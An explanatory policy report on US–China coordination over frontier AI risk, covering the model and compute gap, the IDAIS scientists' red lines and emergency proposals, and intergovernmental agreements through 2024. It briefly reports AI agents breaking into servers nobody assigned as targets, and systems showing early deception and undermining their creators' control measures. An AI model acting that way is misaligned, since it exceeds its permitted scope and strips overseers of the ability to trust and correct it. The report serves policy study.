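# US–China Coordination on Frontier AI Risk

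## What coordination on frontier AI risk means and where the two countries stand

The United States and China build nearly all of the world's frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Coordination on frontier AI risk is what the two countries do jointly, or agree to do in parallel, to keep those models from causing serious harm. It can range from a line in a summit communiqué to a treaty with inspectors. President Donald Trump and China's leader, Xi Jinping, discussed AI when they met in 2026, and by early December their governments had narrow agreements on it.

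The Trump administration prefers to call artificial intelligence "super intelligence", and the Chinese side agreed in September 2026 to use the term too, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). In the two governments' texts, the term therefore covers AI in general. This can mislead readers because researchers usually reserve it for a hypothetical machine far more capable than any human.

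### Three risks that cross borders

Misuse is the deliberate use of AI to do harm, for example in cyberattacks or weapons development. A government can require its own companies to train their models to refuse dangerous requests. It can also require pre-release testing, which checks a model for dangerous abilities or failures before the public can use it. Neither measure covers models from abroad. According to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026), leading Chinese developers publish many of their systems as open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter, including to remove the guardrails.

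An October 2026 experiment illustrates the stakes. Software makers often publish the code of a security fix before the update reaches users, which gives attackers a short window to act. Epoch AI, a group that measures AI progress, tested whether GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, could exploit that window. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the model turned fixes for the Firefox browser into working one-click attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

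Hardware limits who can do this with the very largest models. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, takes up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla, the nonprofit behind Firefox, lists 64 or more AI chips in its configuration for running it. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* explains that most people who hold a copy cannot use it. A well-funded group could rent the machines, however. Defenders can use open models too. Hugging Face, an American company that hosts them, used Z.ai's GLM-5.2 to help protect itself during a breach involving OpenAI. Its chief, Clem Delangue, argues in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* that a system which stops one attack can fend off millions more. The same article includes the counterargument that attackers adapt faster, since a hospital cannot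 change its tactics in a week as a ransomware crew does.

China has the same problem with American models. Chen Yixin, the head of China's spy agency, the Ministry of State Security, warned in September that people could use Anthropic's and OpenAI's models to attack the country's critical infrastructure, according to an Associated Press report published by Boston 25 News. Both companies restrict access to their models in China, but that doesn't stop an attacker who uses them from outside China.

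Accidents between militaries can happen without a malicious user. An AI-assisted warning system on a ship might misidentify a routine patrol flight as an attack, or a software agent on a spying mission might stray into the other side's command network. The officers on the receiving end would have little time and couldn't easily tell a malfunction from an order. Careful testing in one country makes its own systems less likely to malfunction, but it doesn't make the other country's systems safer or help anyone there interpret a strange event correctly.

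Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, constrain or shut down an AI system. This is the AI risk that a country acting alone can do least to protect itself from. A system that escaped its developers in one country could, in principle, copy itself onto computers in another, and an extinction-level catastrophe would also harm a country that had been careful. Analysts who spoke to ABC News agreed that such an event would devastate both countries but disagreed about how likely it is. In the judgement of one senior safety researcher at Anthropic, there is a 10% chance that AI could kill all humans within a decade.

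### From a shared statement to a verified limit

Forms of coordination differ mostly in how much they require of the parties. A shared statement requires very little, since each government endorses a principle, such as that humans must stay in control of AI, and changes nothing at home. It can still be useful as a first step. Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University told the Associated Press before the September summit that Trump and Xi needed only to acknowledge that AI poses risks to both countries, because that would create political space for officials to go further.

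Exchanging information is a more demanding level of coordination, because each side tells the other something about its safety research, test methods or rules and has to decide what it can reveal without giving away a technical advantage or a weakness. The dialogue channel that the White House announced after the September summit is at this level, and a follow-up exchange is set for November.

Incident warnings require a standing incident channel, a direct line through which one government warns the other of a serious event involving an AI system. To use it, a government must learn of the event, which usually means a company has to report it promptly. The two governments must also have agreed on what counts as serious. Candour is probably the hardest requirement, because the warning country has to admit a failure to a rival, perhaps before it understands the failure itself.

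Under common testing standards, both countries test for the same dangers in the same way, so each can interpret the other's results. They must agree on the technical details of the tests and have some access to each other's models or results. They might also agree on what a developer must show in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Allies already do some of this. In July 2026, British and American government testers jointly examined a Chinese model's cyber capabilities, as described in UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

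Binding limits require each country to give up something it might want. The limit may be a red line, meaning a capability or behaviour that AI systems must never have or show, or a cap on compute, the processing used to train or run AI. Developers often count compute in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Each government would have to impose the limit on its own companies by law. For a cap, the two would also have to agree on a number, which is difficult. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train GPT-5, though this figure is speculative, and that Moonshot used about 5.8 × 10²⁴ for Kimi K2.5. The two models score almost the same on Epoch's index of general ability (150 and 148). A cap of 10²⁵ FLOP would have ruled out the American model but allowed the Chinese one, which was nearly as capable and came out about half a year later.

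Verified limits add a way for each side to check that the other is complying, which may mean opening data centres, chips or company records to a rival. Some facts can be observed without the other side's permission. Epoch AI, for example, estimates the capacity of data centres partly from satellite pictures of their cooling equipment. But these pictures can't show whether the chips inside are training a new model or running an existing one for customers.

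Countries don't have to take these steps in order. A warning line can work between governments that share no testing standards. Two governments could also sign a binding limit without any way to check compliance, but each would then have to rely on the other's word.

### Who does the talking

Diplomats classify talks by who takes part. Track-one talks are between officials who represent their governments and can commit them. Track-two talks are between experts who do not represent their governments, such as scientists, retired officials and company researchers. These experts can propose ideas that no serving official could risk raising, but nobody has to act on their conclusions. The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), where Western and Chinese scientists have met since 2023, are track two.

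Trump is the central figure on the American side. He has repeatedly said that the nation that leads on AI "wins" and has warned that regulation would help China. The Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, wants American companies to develop more open models to counter Chinese ones. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models, including Chinese ones, for the US government. Anthropic makes the Claude models, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for both tight limits on chip sales to China and cooperation with China on the pace of development. OpenAI, which makes the GPT models, called in September for governments and infrastructure operators to set up secure channels for sharing information about threats. Nvidia makes the most advanced AI chips and, under Jensen Huang, has generally favoured selling some of them to China.

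On the Chinese side, Xi told the September summit that AI must always remain under human control. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs speaks for China in public disputes over AI governance and dismissed Amodei's proposals as fearmongering. The Ministry of State Security treats foreign AI as a threat to political security as well as to computer networks. Among Chinese developers, Moonshot makes the Kimi models, Z.ai makes the GLM models, and DeepSeek is known for training powerful models with comparatively little compute. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance are large technology groups that develop AI alongside other, profitable businesses. Huawei makes China's main alternative to Nvidia's chips.

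Each government is also gathering partners. China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in July 2026 with 29 founding members, including Russia and Pakistan. The United States started Pax Silica in 2025 to work with countries such as Japan, Britain and Australia on AI supply chains.

### The gap in models

According to Epoch AI's index, every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American. Over that period, Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

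Late in 2026 the strongest Chinese open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has 3 trillion parameters. Franzen (2026) reported in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* that at its October launch the model outscored OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. On December 3 it had 337 points on another Artificial Analysis index, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 with 368, according to a comparison by the engineer Sebastian Raschka in HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*.

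Analysts usually convert such scores into time by counting how many months earlier a leading model first did as well. CAISI used a set of benchmarks. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) used hacking tasks and found that GLM-5.2 (June 2026) matched Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) on narrow tasks but only Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) on longer ones. Mozilla compared the length of the tasks that models can complete.

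| Source and date | Models and abilities | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, general ability | about 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open-weight models, general ability | 4 months on average |
| UK AISI, summer 2026 | GLM-5.2, cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| Mozilla, via Tom's Hardware, September 2026 | Best open-weight models, length of tasks | about 4.4 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3, cyber | 6 to 7 months |
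| Raschka, via HeadTopics, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, general ability, on the day its weights came out | 64 days |

The 64-day figure is the most favourable to China. It measures the lag on the day the model was released, and that lag grows until the developer releases something better. By December 3, 93 days had passed since an American model first reached Kimi K3.1 Pro's score. Results for hacking are generally less favourable to the open models than results for general ability, and cyberattacks are among the misuses that governments fear most.

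It is unclear whether the gap is closing. UK AISI's range of four to seven months was down from the six to 10 months it had found for earlier open-weight models, but Epoch's average for general ability rose from about three months in October 2025 to four in 2026. Overall, the best Chinese models appear to trail by two to eight months, depending on the model and the test. All these comparisons use models that testers could access, so they leave out any that companies in either country keep private.

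### The gap in computing capacity

The difference in hardware is far larger. Analysts measure it in H100-equivalents, which ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* calculates by dividing a chip's peak speed by that of Nvidia's H100. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest AI data centres in China, held about 81,000 H100-equivalents in November 2026, four times as many as in June 2025. That was about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest such site in the world, according to Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*. Epoch expects Horinger to reach 141,000 H100-equivalents early in 2028, but Colossus 2 will grow as well.

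A shortage of chips limits China's AI computing. The country generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* argues that power cannot make up for missing chips. Nvidia's newest chips are about 2.5 times as energy-efficient as Huawei's, so a Chinese site using Huawei chips would do about 40% of the computing of an American site with the same power supply. Huawei also makes far fewer chips. Their combined computing power in 2026 will be less than 4% of what Nvidia ships, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, which cites Epoch AI. The main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that feeds data to an AI chip. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in usable memory to shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028, while its advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory grows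 from nearly threefold to ninefold.

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, puts America's overall advantage over China in compute for training AI at about 16 to one. It estimates that China has access to 4.6 million H100-equivalents and will have access to 8.8 million in 2027. China's access to much of this supply is insecure. Nearly a quarter consists of chips that Chinese companies use remotely in other countries, and another fifth consists of smuggled chips, according to Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*.

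A sixteenfold advantage in hardware has therefore produced a lead of roughly half a year. The Institute for Progress credits much of China's success to distillation, training one model on the outputs of another to copy its abilities. Beijing rejects the American accusations of aggressive copying. Efficient training also helps explain China's success. The lead may change because new American export controls, rules requiring a licence to sell or provide certain goods or services abroad, threaten the remote access on which Chinese developers depend. Tencent's president has already said that training of the company's Hunyuan models will slow. Smaller companies such as Moonshot and Z.ai, which make the best open-weight models, are more exposed because they have no other business to support them.

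## What Western and Chinese scientists have jointly proposed since 2023

Scientists from China and the West began drafting joint proposals on frontier AI in October 2023, well before Trump and Xi discussed the subject. They have done most of this work through IDAIS, which has issued a joint statement at each of its five meetings. In the early statements, the scientists asked governments to forbid certain abilities before any AI system had them. By April 2026 they accepted that some dangerous abilities had arrived and asked governments to contain the damage.

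### How the scientists write a statement

Four people founded the series, according to Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University in Beijing have both won the Turing Award, the best-known prize in computer science. Stuart Russell is a professor at the University of California, Berkeley. Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the Chinese search company Baidu, founded an AI institute at Tsinghua. The Safe AI Forum organises the meetings, usually with a local partner. In Beijing the partner was the Beijing Academy of AI, a research institute funded by the Chinese government and the city of Beijing.

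Most of the guests are computer scientists, but they also include governance experts, former officials and company researchers. Geoffrey Hinton, another Turing Award winner, has signed statements since the second meeting. Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, and Xue Lan, who directs Tsinghua's institute for international AI governance, are regulars too. According to IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world*, the number of signatories grew from 19 at the first meeting to 32 at the fourth.

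Much of the method matches the advice Guest, Aird and Heide (2023) gave organisers of such meetings in *International AI safety dialogues*. Heide now runs the Safe AI Forum. The three recommended treating a meeting as a joint search for the truth, keeping confidential who said what, and inviting people from third countries so that the talks feel less like a contest between two sides. They also saw a case for publishing a joint text afterwards. If each country believes the other will ignore the danger, both may skip precautions they would have taken together, and a joint text can correct that belief. The meetings also carry risks, because participants might accidentally reveal how to build stronger models, or officials at home might accuse them of running their own foreign policy.

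Guest and colleagues suggested neutral places such as Singapore or Switzerland. IDAIS has met twice in Britain, twice in China and once in Italy, but never in the United States.

The scientists discuss the technical and policy questions and agree on a text before presenting it to outsiders. Each participant decides whether to sign. More than 20 experts attended the first meeting but only some signed, according to Tsinghua AIR, the institute that Zhang founded. In Beijing, the scientists presented their text to senior Chinese officials and chief executives on the second day. FAR.AI, the Safe AI Forum's parent organisation, reported in *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024) that the officials "expressed enthusiasm". The audience in Venice included policymakers and Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and the audience in Shanghai was again senior Chinese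 officials and company executives. The organisers' accounts describe no similar session with serving American officials.

| Meeting | Dates | Main subject |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford | 18–20 October 2023 | The case for global action |
| Beijing | 10–11 March 2024 | Red lines |
| Venice | 5–8 September 2024 | Enforcing the red lines and preparing for emergencies |
| Shanghai | 22–25 July 2025 | Deception by AI systems |
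| London | 17–19 April 2026 | Cyberattacks and biological misuse |

### The Beijing red lines

At Oxford, the signatories had already asked governments to define red lines and to shut down any system that crossed one, along with all its copies. They didn't say what the lines should be. Their other requests included independent audits of developers and government monitoring of large data centres, and the full list is in CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023).

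Five months later, the Beijing group proposed five lines and described the list as incomplete. The text is in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024):

- An AI system must not be able to copy or improve itself unless people explicitly approve and help. Creating a new system of similar or greater ability counts as copying.
- It must not take actions that "unduly" increase its power and influence.
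- It must not substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the conventions on biological and chemical weapons.
- It must not be able to "autonomously execute cyberattacks resulting in serious financial losses or equivalent harm".
- It must not be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could or would cross any of the other four lines.

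The red lines on copying, cyberattacks and deception prohibit abilities that testers can look for before release, while the red line on power prohibits conduct that may become visible only once a system is in use. Enforcing the rest of the list depends on the red line on deception, because test results are unreliable if the system can fake them.

To enforce the lines, the scientists wanted each government to register AI models and training runs above a set level of compute or capability. Registration would let a government see which advanced systems exist on its territory and stop their distribution. Developers would have to use thorough testing, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proof to show convincingly that their systems won't cross a line. The signatories also asked AI developers and government funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

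International auditors would check whether a country's rules met a common standard, and a country that failed would lose access to global AI markets. That threat would probably have little force between the United States and China now. OpenAI and Anthropic already restrict access to their models in China, so they have few sales there to lose. Many of the strongest Chinese models are free downloads, which are hard to keep out of any market. The threat might work better where companies from both countries compete for paying customers, but governments there would have to agree to close their markets together.

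In May 2024, *Science* published *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a longer argument for similar measures. The paper noted that companies were investing heavily in more capable and autonomous systems, while only an estimated 1–3% of AI publications dealt with safety. It, too, called for a third of research budgets to go to safety. Its 25 authors included Zhang, Xue and Gao Qiqi, a Chinese political scientist who signed the IDAIS statement in Shanghai a year later.

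The paper also went beyond the Beijing text. It proposed rules that tighten automatically when models reach certain levels of ability and relax if progress slows. It argued that governments must be ready to license the development of exceptionally capable models and to halt it if worrying abilities appear. It also called for holding developers legally responsible for harms they could reasonably have foreseen and prevented.

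### The Venice plan for enforcement

The Venice meeting was about how to stop anyone from crossing the red lines set in Beijing. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) proposed emergency preparedness agreements, a safety assurance framework and independent research on verification.

Under the emergency agreements, each country would have an authority able to detect and respond to AI incidents at home. These authorities would meet through an international body and commit to a minimum set of measures: registering models, disclosing information about them, reporting incidents, and drawing up contingency plans. They would also agree on tripwires, signals that set off a response chosen in advance. Deciding beforehand matters because two rival governments are unlikely to negotiate well during a crisis. The Venice text has little on how one government would warn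 the other.

The safety assurance framework would apply to companies. Regulators would set early-warning thresholds, which are levels of ability that suggest a model may be close to a red line. A model below the thresholds would need only limited testing. If a model exceeded them, its developer would have to submit a safety case, which the signatories defined as a quantitative analysis that would convince the scientific community that the model is safe. Independent auditors would get access to the company's staff, systems and records. A government could also require outside experts to approve the safety case before the developer trained the model further or released it.

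Oversight would continue after release because a model may behave differently when it interacts with millions of users and other AI systems. Automated checks would test whether the safety case's assumptions still held and would shut the model down if someone used it outside the intended conditions. Developers cannot apply these checks or shutdowns to copies of an open-weight model that other people run.

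The third proposal was for research that would let a government check a developer's safety claims, and perhaps eventually another government's. New international funds would pay for it. The scientists slightly lowered their earlier demand for a third of research budgets, asking instead that the funds grow to "a significant fraction" of global spending on AI research.

Futurism criticised the Venice signatories for saying a lot about what to do and little about what the risks are or how they might arise. That is fair to the document on its own, although the signatories relied on the Beijing list to describe the dangers. A harder problem is that they asked governments to cooperate on safety separately from the contest over capabilities, when knowing how to test a model for hacking skill can also help someone train a model to hack better. Guest and colleagues had warned a year earlier that institutions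 may keep their people away from such talks for fear of giving technical knowledge to a rival.

### From future dangers to present ones

The earlier statements mostly described future risks. In Shanghai in July 2025, the signatories declared that some existing AI systems had already shown the ability and tendency to undermine their creators' safety and control measures. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) interpreted the change of tense as a sign of greater urgency. Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, isn't a neutral observer, because its chief executive, Brian Tse, signed the statement.

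The Shanghai group reported early signs of deception, which was the fifth Beijing red line and would make every other test unreliable. The group again asked developers for safety assurance. It also called for verifiable red lines, an international body to coordinate standards, and research into systems that are safe by design, so that developers do not have to add safety afterwards.

The London group mainly recommended that states recognise a common threat, the spread of AI that can help people carry out cyberattacks or biological attacks. They said the United States and China had a particular responsibility to coordinate. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) contains the full text in both languages. The scientists predicted that non-state actors with minimal capacity would gain some state-level hacking abilities within a year. They wrote that "some damage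 is now likely" because preparation had lagged.

To reduce the risk of cyberattacks, the scientists wanted governments and developers to agree on levels of hacking ability that would trigger testing before release and, where necessary, a delay. A "legal compact" would back this up, since they didn't think voluntary promises were enough. Defenders would get new models early so they could fix weaknesses before attackers found them, and users of the most dangerous models would have to prove their identity. The leading AI countries would also share signs of AI-enabled attacks with one another.

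On biology, the scientists reported that in two years AI systems had gone from well below PhD-level experts to above them on open-ended questions, experimental protocols and laboratory troubleshooting. They asked governments to require companies that make DNA and other genetic material to screen their orders. For open-weight models, they recommended removing the most dangerous biological knowledge from the training data. This is one of the few precautions that can still work after a model is published, though they admitted that it would only slow the spread.

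The London text contains no red lines, registration scheme, market-access penalties or required share of research budgets. It mentions loss of control mainly to say that the cyber problem should serve as a warning of that danger. The scientists probably made their request easier for governments to accept, because Washington and Beijing can both see themselves as victims of criminals and terrorists, and neither has to discuss its own hacking. But the statement doesn't cover attacks by states, which each government suspects the other of preparing.

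### Has an AI system crossed the cyberattack line?

In December 2026 UK AISI published a result that is directly relevant to the fourth Beijing line. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke into a well-protected simulated company network in all 12 attempts, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The median cost was $168, and the fastest run cost about $50. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run it finished, at a median cost of $429, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. UK AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would succeed.

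Whether this crosses the line depends on four expressions that the Beijing scientists did not define.

"Able to" could refer to a model or to the product that the public uses. UK AISI switched off the safeguards that normally stop the models from helping with attacks. That doesn't matter if the line applies to the model itself, but if it applies to the product, the test doesn't show whether the product crosses it. The distinction makes little difference for an open-weight model, whose users can remove the safeguards.

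"Autonomously" could mean that the AI does the work alone or that it also chooses to attack. The testers gave the models a goal, and the models worked out the rest. In July 2026, during a different test, OpenAI's agents went further and broke into servers at Hugging Face, which nobody had assigned to them as a target. *From chatbots to hackers* (Sharma, 2026) reports that about 700 agents took part. They obtained some private information. Google found a case that fits the first meaning. In November it described what it called the first observed attack in which an AI system discovered and exploited software flaws without human intervention, according to Rediff's *Google Detects First AI-Led Autonomous Cyberattack* (2026). But a person had set up that system and seemed to be interested in French websites.

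Breaking into a simulated company presumably isn't a "cyberattack", because there is no victim. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists other differences from real life: the network was small, no human defenders were on duty, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than UK AISI had intended. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the result doesn't prove that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation.

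The scientists did not put a figure on "serious financial losses or equivalent harm." In autumn 2026 a Chinese-speaking hacker used AI agents to target more than 1,200 websites and broke into those of over 100 companies, according to HuffPost Greece's *Reuters* (2026), which relays a Reuters investigation. The agents used DeepSeek's models and Anthropic's Claude Code, and the computing cost about $5,000. The tractor maker Deere found no sign that anyone had reached sensitive information. The appliance company SharkNinja said the attack had affected only a secondary page with user instructions. Each loss looks small, but the scientists did not say whether to add such losses together, or whether stolen medical or personal data would count as equivalent harm.

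The line has probably been crossed if it is read literally, because it concerns what a system is able to do and doesn't require the victim to be well defended. Someone who controls a company's research network can steal its secrets or hold them for ransom, although UK AISI did not test that last step. If the line requires an actual attack with large, documented losses, none of these cases clearly qualifies.

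OpenAI's framework has a tighter definition. OpenAI calls a model's hacking ability "Critical" if the model can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from only a high-level goal. It is also Critical if the model can find previously unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems and develop working attacks on them without human help. This definition specifies what autonomy means and how strong the target must be, and it does not depend on losses. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that the model had reached this level.

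Two governments could go further and specify a standard test network, a maximum budget and a success rate, so that GPT-6.2 Astra, tested with its safeguards switched off, would either pass or fail. The Beijing signatories had asked for such work before there was a meaningful risk of a system crossing a red line. By the time models had the ability, there was no internationally agreed test and nobody had the authority to announce a result.

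### Did governments take up the proposals?

Several of the scientists' ideas later appeared in officially backed texts. At the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, companies promised not to develop or deploy systems whose risks they couldn't sufficiently reduce, and 27 countries and the EU agreed to work on thresholds for severe risks, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 27 nations and EU to set red lines*. China's main AI conference, the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, issued a Global AI Governance Action Plan in July 2025 and the *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* a year later.

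| What the scientists asked for | What appeared later |
|---|---|
| Red lines (Beijing, March 2024) | Work on risk thresholds (Seoul, May 2024) |
| Incident reporting and contingency plans (Venice, September 2024) | Emergency response and a global framework for sharing information on threats (Action Plan, July 2025) |
| Safety frameworks that countries mutually recognise (Venice) | Shared platforms for mutually recognised safety tests (Action Plan) |
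| Protection of critical infrastructure (London, April 2026) | A warning that frontier AI may threaten critical infrastructure (WAIC, July 2026) |
| A third of research budgets for safety (Oxford and Beijing) | A call for more safety research, with no share attached (Action Plan) |
| Market access that depends on audits (Beijing) | Nothing comparable in these texts |

The Action Plan is official only in a qualified sense. Concordia AI points out that China's central government did not issue it directly, and that the plan doesn't name a government body to carry it out.

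It is much harder to show that the scientists caused any of this. The Seoul commitments came two months after the Beijing meeting, and Tse urged countries to agree on red lines in a speech at the summit, according to Concordia AI. But Anthropic had published a policy with risk thresholds in September 2023, before IDAIS first met, and the Venice signatories described their thresholds as building on such company policies. Similarly, the hacking incidents of 2026 may have influenced that year's warning about critical infrastructure more than the London statement did.

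The most direct testimony comes from Zhang. FAR.AI's *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024) quotes him as saying that many governments, including China's, had used IDAIS statements as references in writing policies and regulations. Zhang is well placed to know, but he is also a founder of IDAIS, and he didn't name any of the policies.

Participants' careers offer somewhat better evidence of IDAIS's influence in China. In 2025 a group of Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association as a counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) credits its creation to leading Chinese experts. A Chinese planning official confirmed that the government had supported it, and Yao and Xue spoke at its first major public session.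 Two signatories of the Shanghai statement, Wei Kai and Hu Naying, work at the state-affiliated think tank that runs the safety commitments of Chinese AI companies. These people clearly carry ideas between the dialogues and the Chinese policy world, but they may have given the same advice without IDAIS.

Ideas about loss of control also reach China's leaders by other routes. Zheng Nanning, a senior computer scientist, briefed the Politburo on AI in April 2025 and warned publicly three months later that self-improving AI could escape human control. He is not among the IDAIS signatories. Hinton met Chen Jining, a member of the Politburo, in Shanghai that July, but the official summary leaves out which risks they discussed. Xi's July 2026 call to "forestall loss of control", which MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes, could therefore have had many sources.

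The best test of influence is whether governments adopted the proposals most distinctive of IDAIS. Many experts were promoting testing, emergency planning and information sharing at the time. Spending a fixed third of research budgets on safety and tying market access to audits are closer to being the scientists' own ideas, but the official texts include neither. The scientists probably helped make severe AI risk a respectable subject in Chinese policy circles. There is little sign that they determined what any government did about it, and even less evidence of influence in Washington.

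### Objections, and the comparison with Pugwash

The signatories can't commit anyone, including their own employers. Zhang Peng, the chief executive of Zhipu AI, signed the Beijing statement. His company, now called Z.ai, later published GLM-5.3, the model that attacked Firefox in Epoch AI's experiment. Z.ai could argue that this does not cross the line set in the Beijing statement, and nobody has the authority to rule otherwise.

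Defenders of track-two talks say that when officials need a proposal, they will already have one that respected people in both countries have endorsed. That seems right, but it means a statement's value depends on whether officials ever use it.

A second criticism is that the agreement reached at these meetings is partly a result of who was invited. Guest and colleagues advised organisers to choose people who are keen to improve AI safety and will engage constructively, which does make for productive meetings. Five of the 31 signatories in Venice worked for the Safe AI Forum or FAR.AI. The lists for the first four meetings do not include Yann LeCun, a prominent sceptic of extinction fears who shared the Turing Award with Bengio and Hinton, or anyone employed by OpenAI or Google DeepMind. The only employee of a leading American developer on those lists is Sam Bowman of Anthropic.

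Self-selection weakens any claim that scientists in general agree. It matters less for the narrower claim that senior people in both countries take extreme risks seriously enough to say so in public. Chinese signatories in particular had reason to be careful about signing proposals for international audits. About 400 scientists signed a separate letter in October 2026, so concern also extends beyond the regular participants.

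Translation causes a subtler problem because the Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security". The English text of the Oxford statement calls for auditors to examine developers' "information security and model safety", and the Chinese version uses *anquan* for both. A Chinese official can therefore endorse AI *anquan* while thinking mainly of political stability or foreign spies, and an American reader may take the endorsement as concern about loss of control.

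The English and Chinese versions of the London text define non-state actors differently. In the English version, they include individuals, criminal groups and other non-governmental entities that intend to misuse AI and are able to. In the Chinese version, they are actors whom no government has authorised. A private company that hacks on a government's orders wouldn't count under the Chinese definition but might under the English one.

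The Beijing list partly avoids the trouble with *anquan* because it describes behaviour, such as a system copying itself without permission, which means the same thing in either language. Guest and colleagues also recommend that experts from both countries write shared glossaries. But clearer words won't settle where the lines should go. In Dong's *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, a Tsinghua scholar argues that scientists can work out what to test and what evidence to require, but that it is naive to expect verification to remove the politics.

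The Beijing signatories invoked the Cold War, when scientific and governmental coordination "helped avert thermonuclear catastrophe". The usual model is the Pugwash Conferences, where Western and Soviet scientists began meeting in 1957 to discuss nuclear weapons. Their record gives reason for both hope and doubt about IDAIS. In 1962, American and Soviet scientists at Pugwash proposed sealed, automatic seismic stations to detect underground nuclear tests. Both governments considered the idea in their negotiations, but they could not agree on inspections, and the treaty they signed in 1963 did not ban underground tests.

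Critics of Pugwash complained that its Soviet participants were close to their government, and the same concern applies to IDAIS. Guest and colleagues expected Chinese participants to have closer official ties on average than Americans, which may limit what they can say and affect how others interpret it. Those ties can also help, because participants with access to officials can pass on what they learn.

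Some Americans at Pugwash also had access to senior officials. Jerome Wiesner attended the Moscow meeting in late 1960 and became President Kennedy's science adviser a few weeks later. IDAIS has regularly put its proposals to senior officials in China, but it has no visible equivalent of Wiesner in the Trump administration.

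## What the two governments have agreed, from Geneva in 2024 to Shenzhen in 2026

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024, two months after the scientists published their red lines in Beijing. The two governments have since backed each other's resolutions at the United Nations, agreed that humans must control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and promised a regular dialogue and an incident channel. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has also announced an understanding on military AI. None of this restricts developing any AI model in either country.

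### Geneva and the two UN resolutions

President Joe Biden and Xi met near San Francisco in November 2023 and agreed to hold the Geneva talks. Officials from the National Security Council and the State Department led the American delegation, and a Foreign Ministry official responsible for North America led the Chinese one. The Americans wanted to compare views on the dangers of advanced AI. They had told reporters beforehand that they would not cooperate on frontier research or negotiate over measures protecting American technology.

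Chinese state radio described the meeting as thorough and constructive but also reported that China had objected there to American restrictions on its AI sector, according to 24 Chasa's *Радио Китай* (2024). In its own account, the White House complained about misuse of AI, including by China. The two governments published separate summaries and no joint statement. Their officials did not hold a second round of talks before Biden left office in January 2025.

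The two governments agreed more easily at the United Nations. On 21 March 2024 the General Assembly adopted resolution 78/265, a US draft on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI, with China among more than 120 co-sponsors. On 1 July it adopted resolution 78/311, a Chinese draft on helping poorer countries build up their AI skills and infrastructure, and the United States was among more than 140 co-sponsors.

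Each government gave up little by supporting the other's resolution, because General Assembly resolutions are not binding and both of these leave out military uses. The texts also show what each country wanted from AI diplomacy. The American one has more on safety and human rights. The Chinese one has more on access to the technology, and it calls for an open and non-discriminatory business environment, which China can cite when it criticises export controls.

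### The pledge on nuclear weapons

Biden and Xi met for the last time in Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024. According to both governments' readouts (official summaries of the meeting), the leaders affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". They also agreed that their countries should develop military AI prudently and responsibly.

The United States, Britain and France had made a similar commitment in 2022. In May 2024 an American official publicly invited China and Russia to match it, and China made its commitment six months later.

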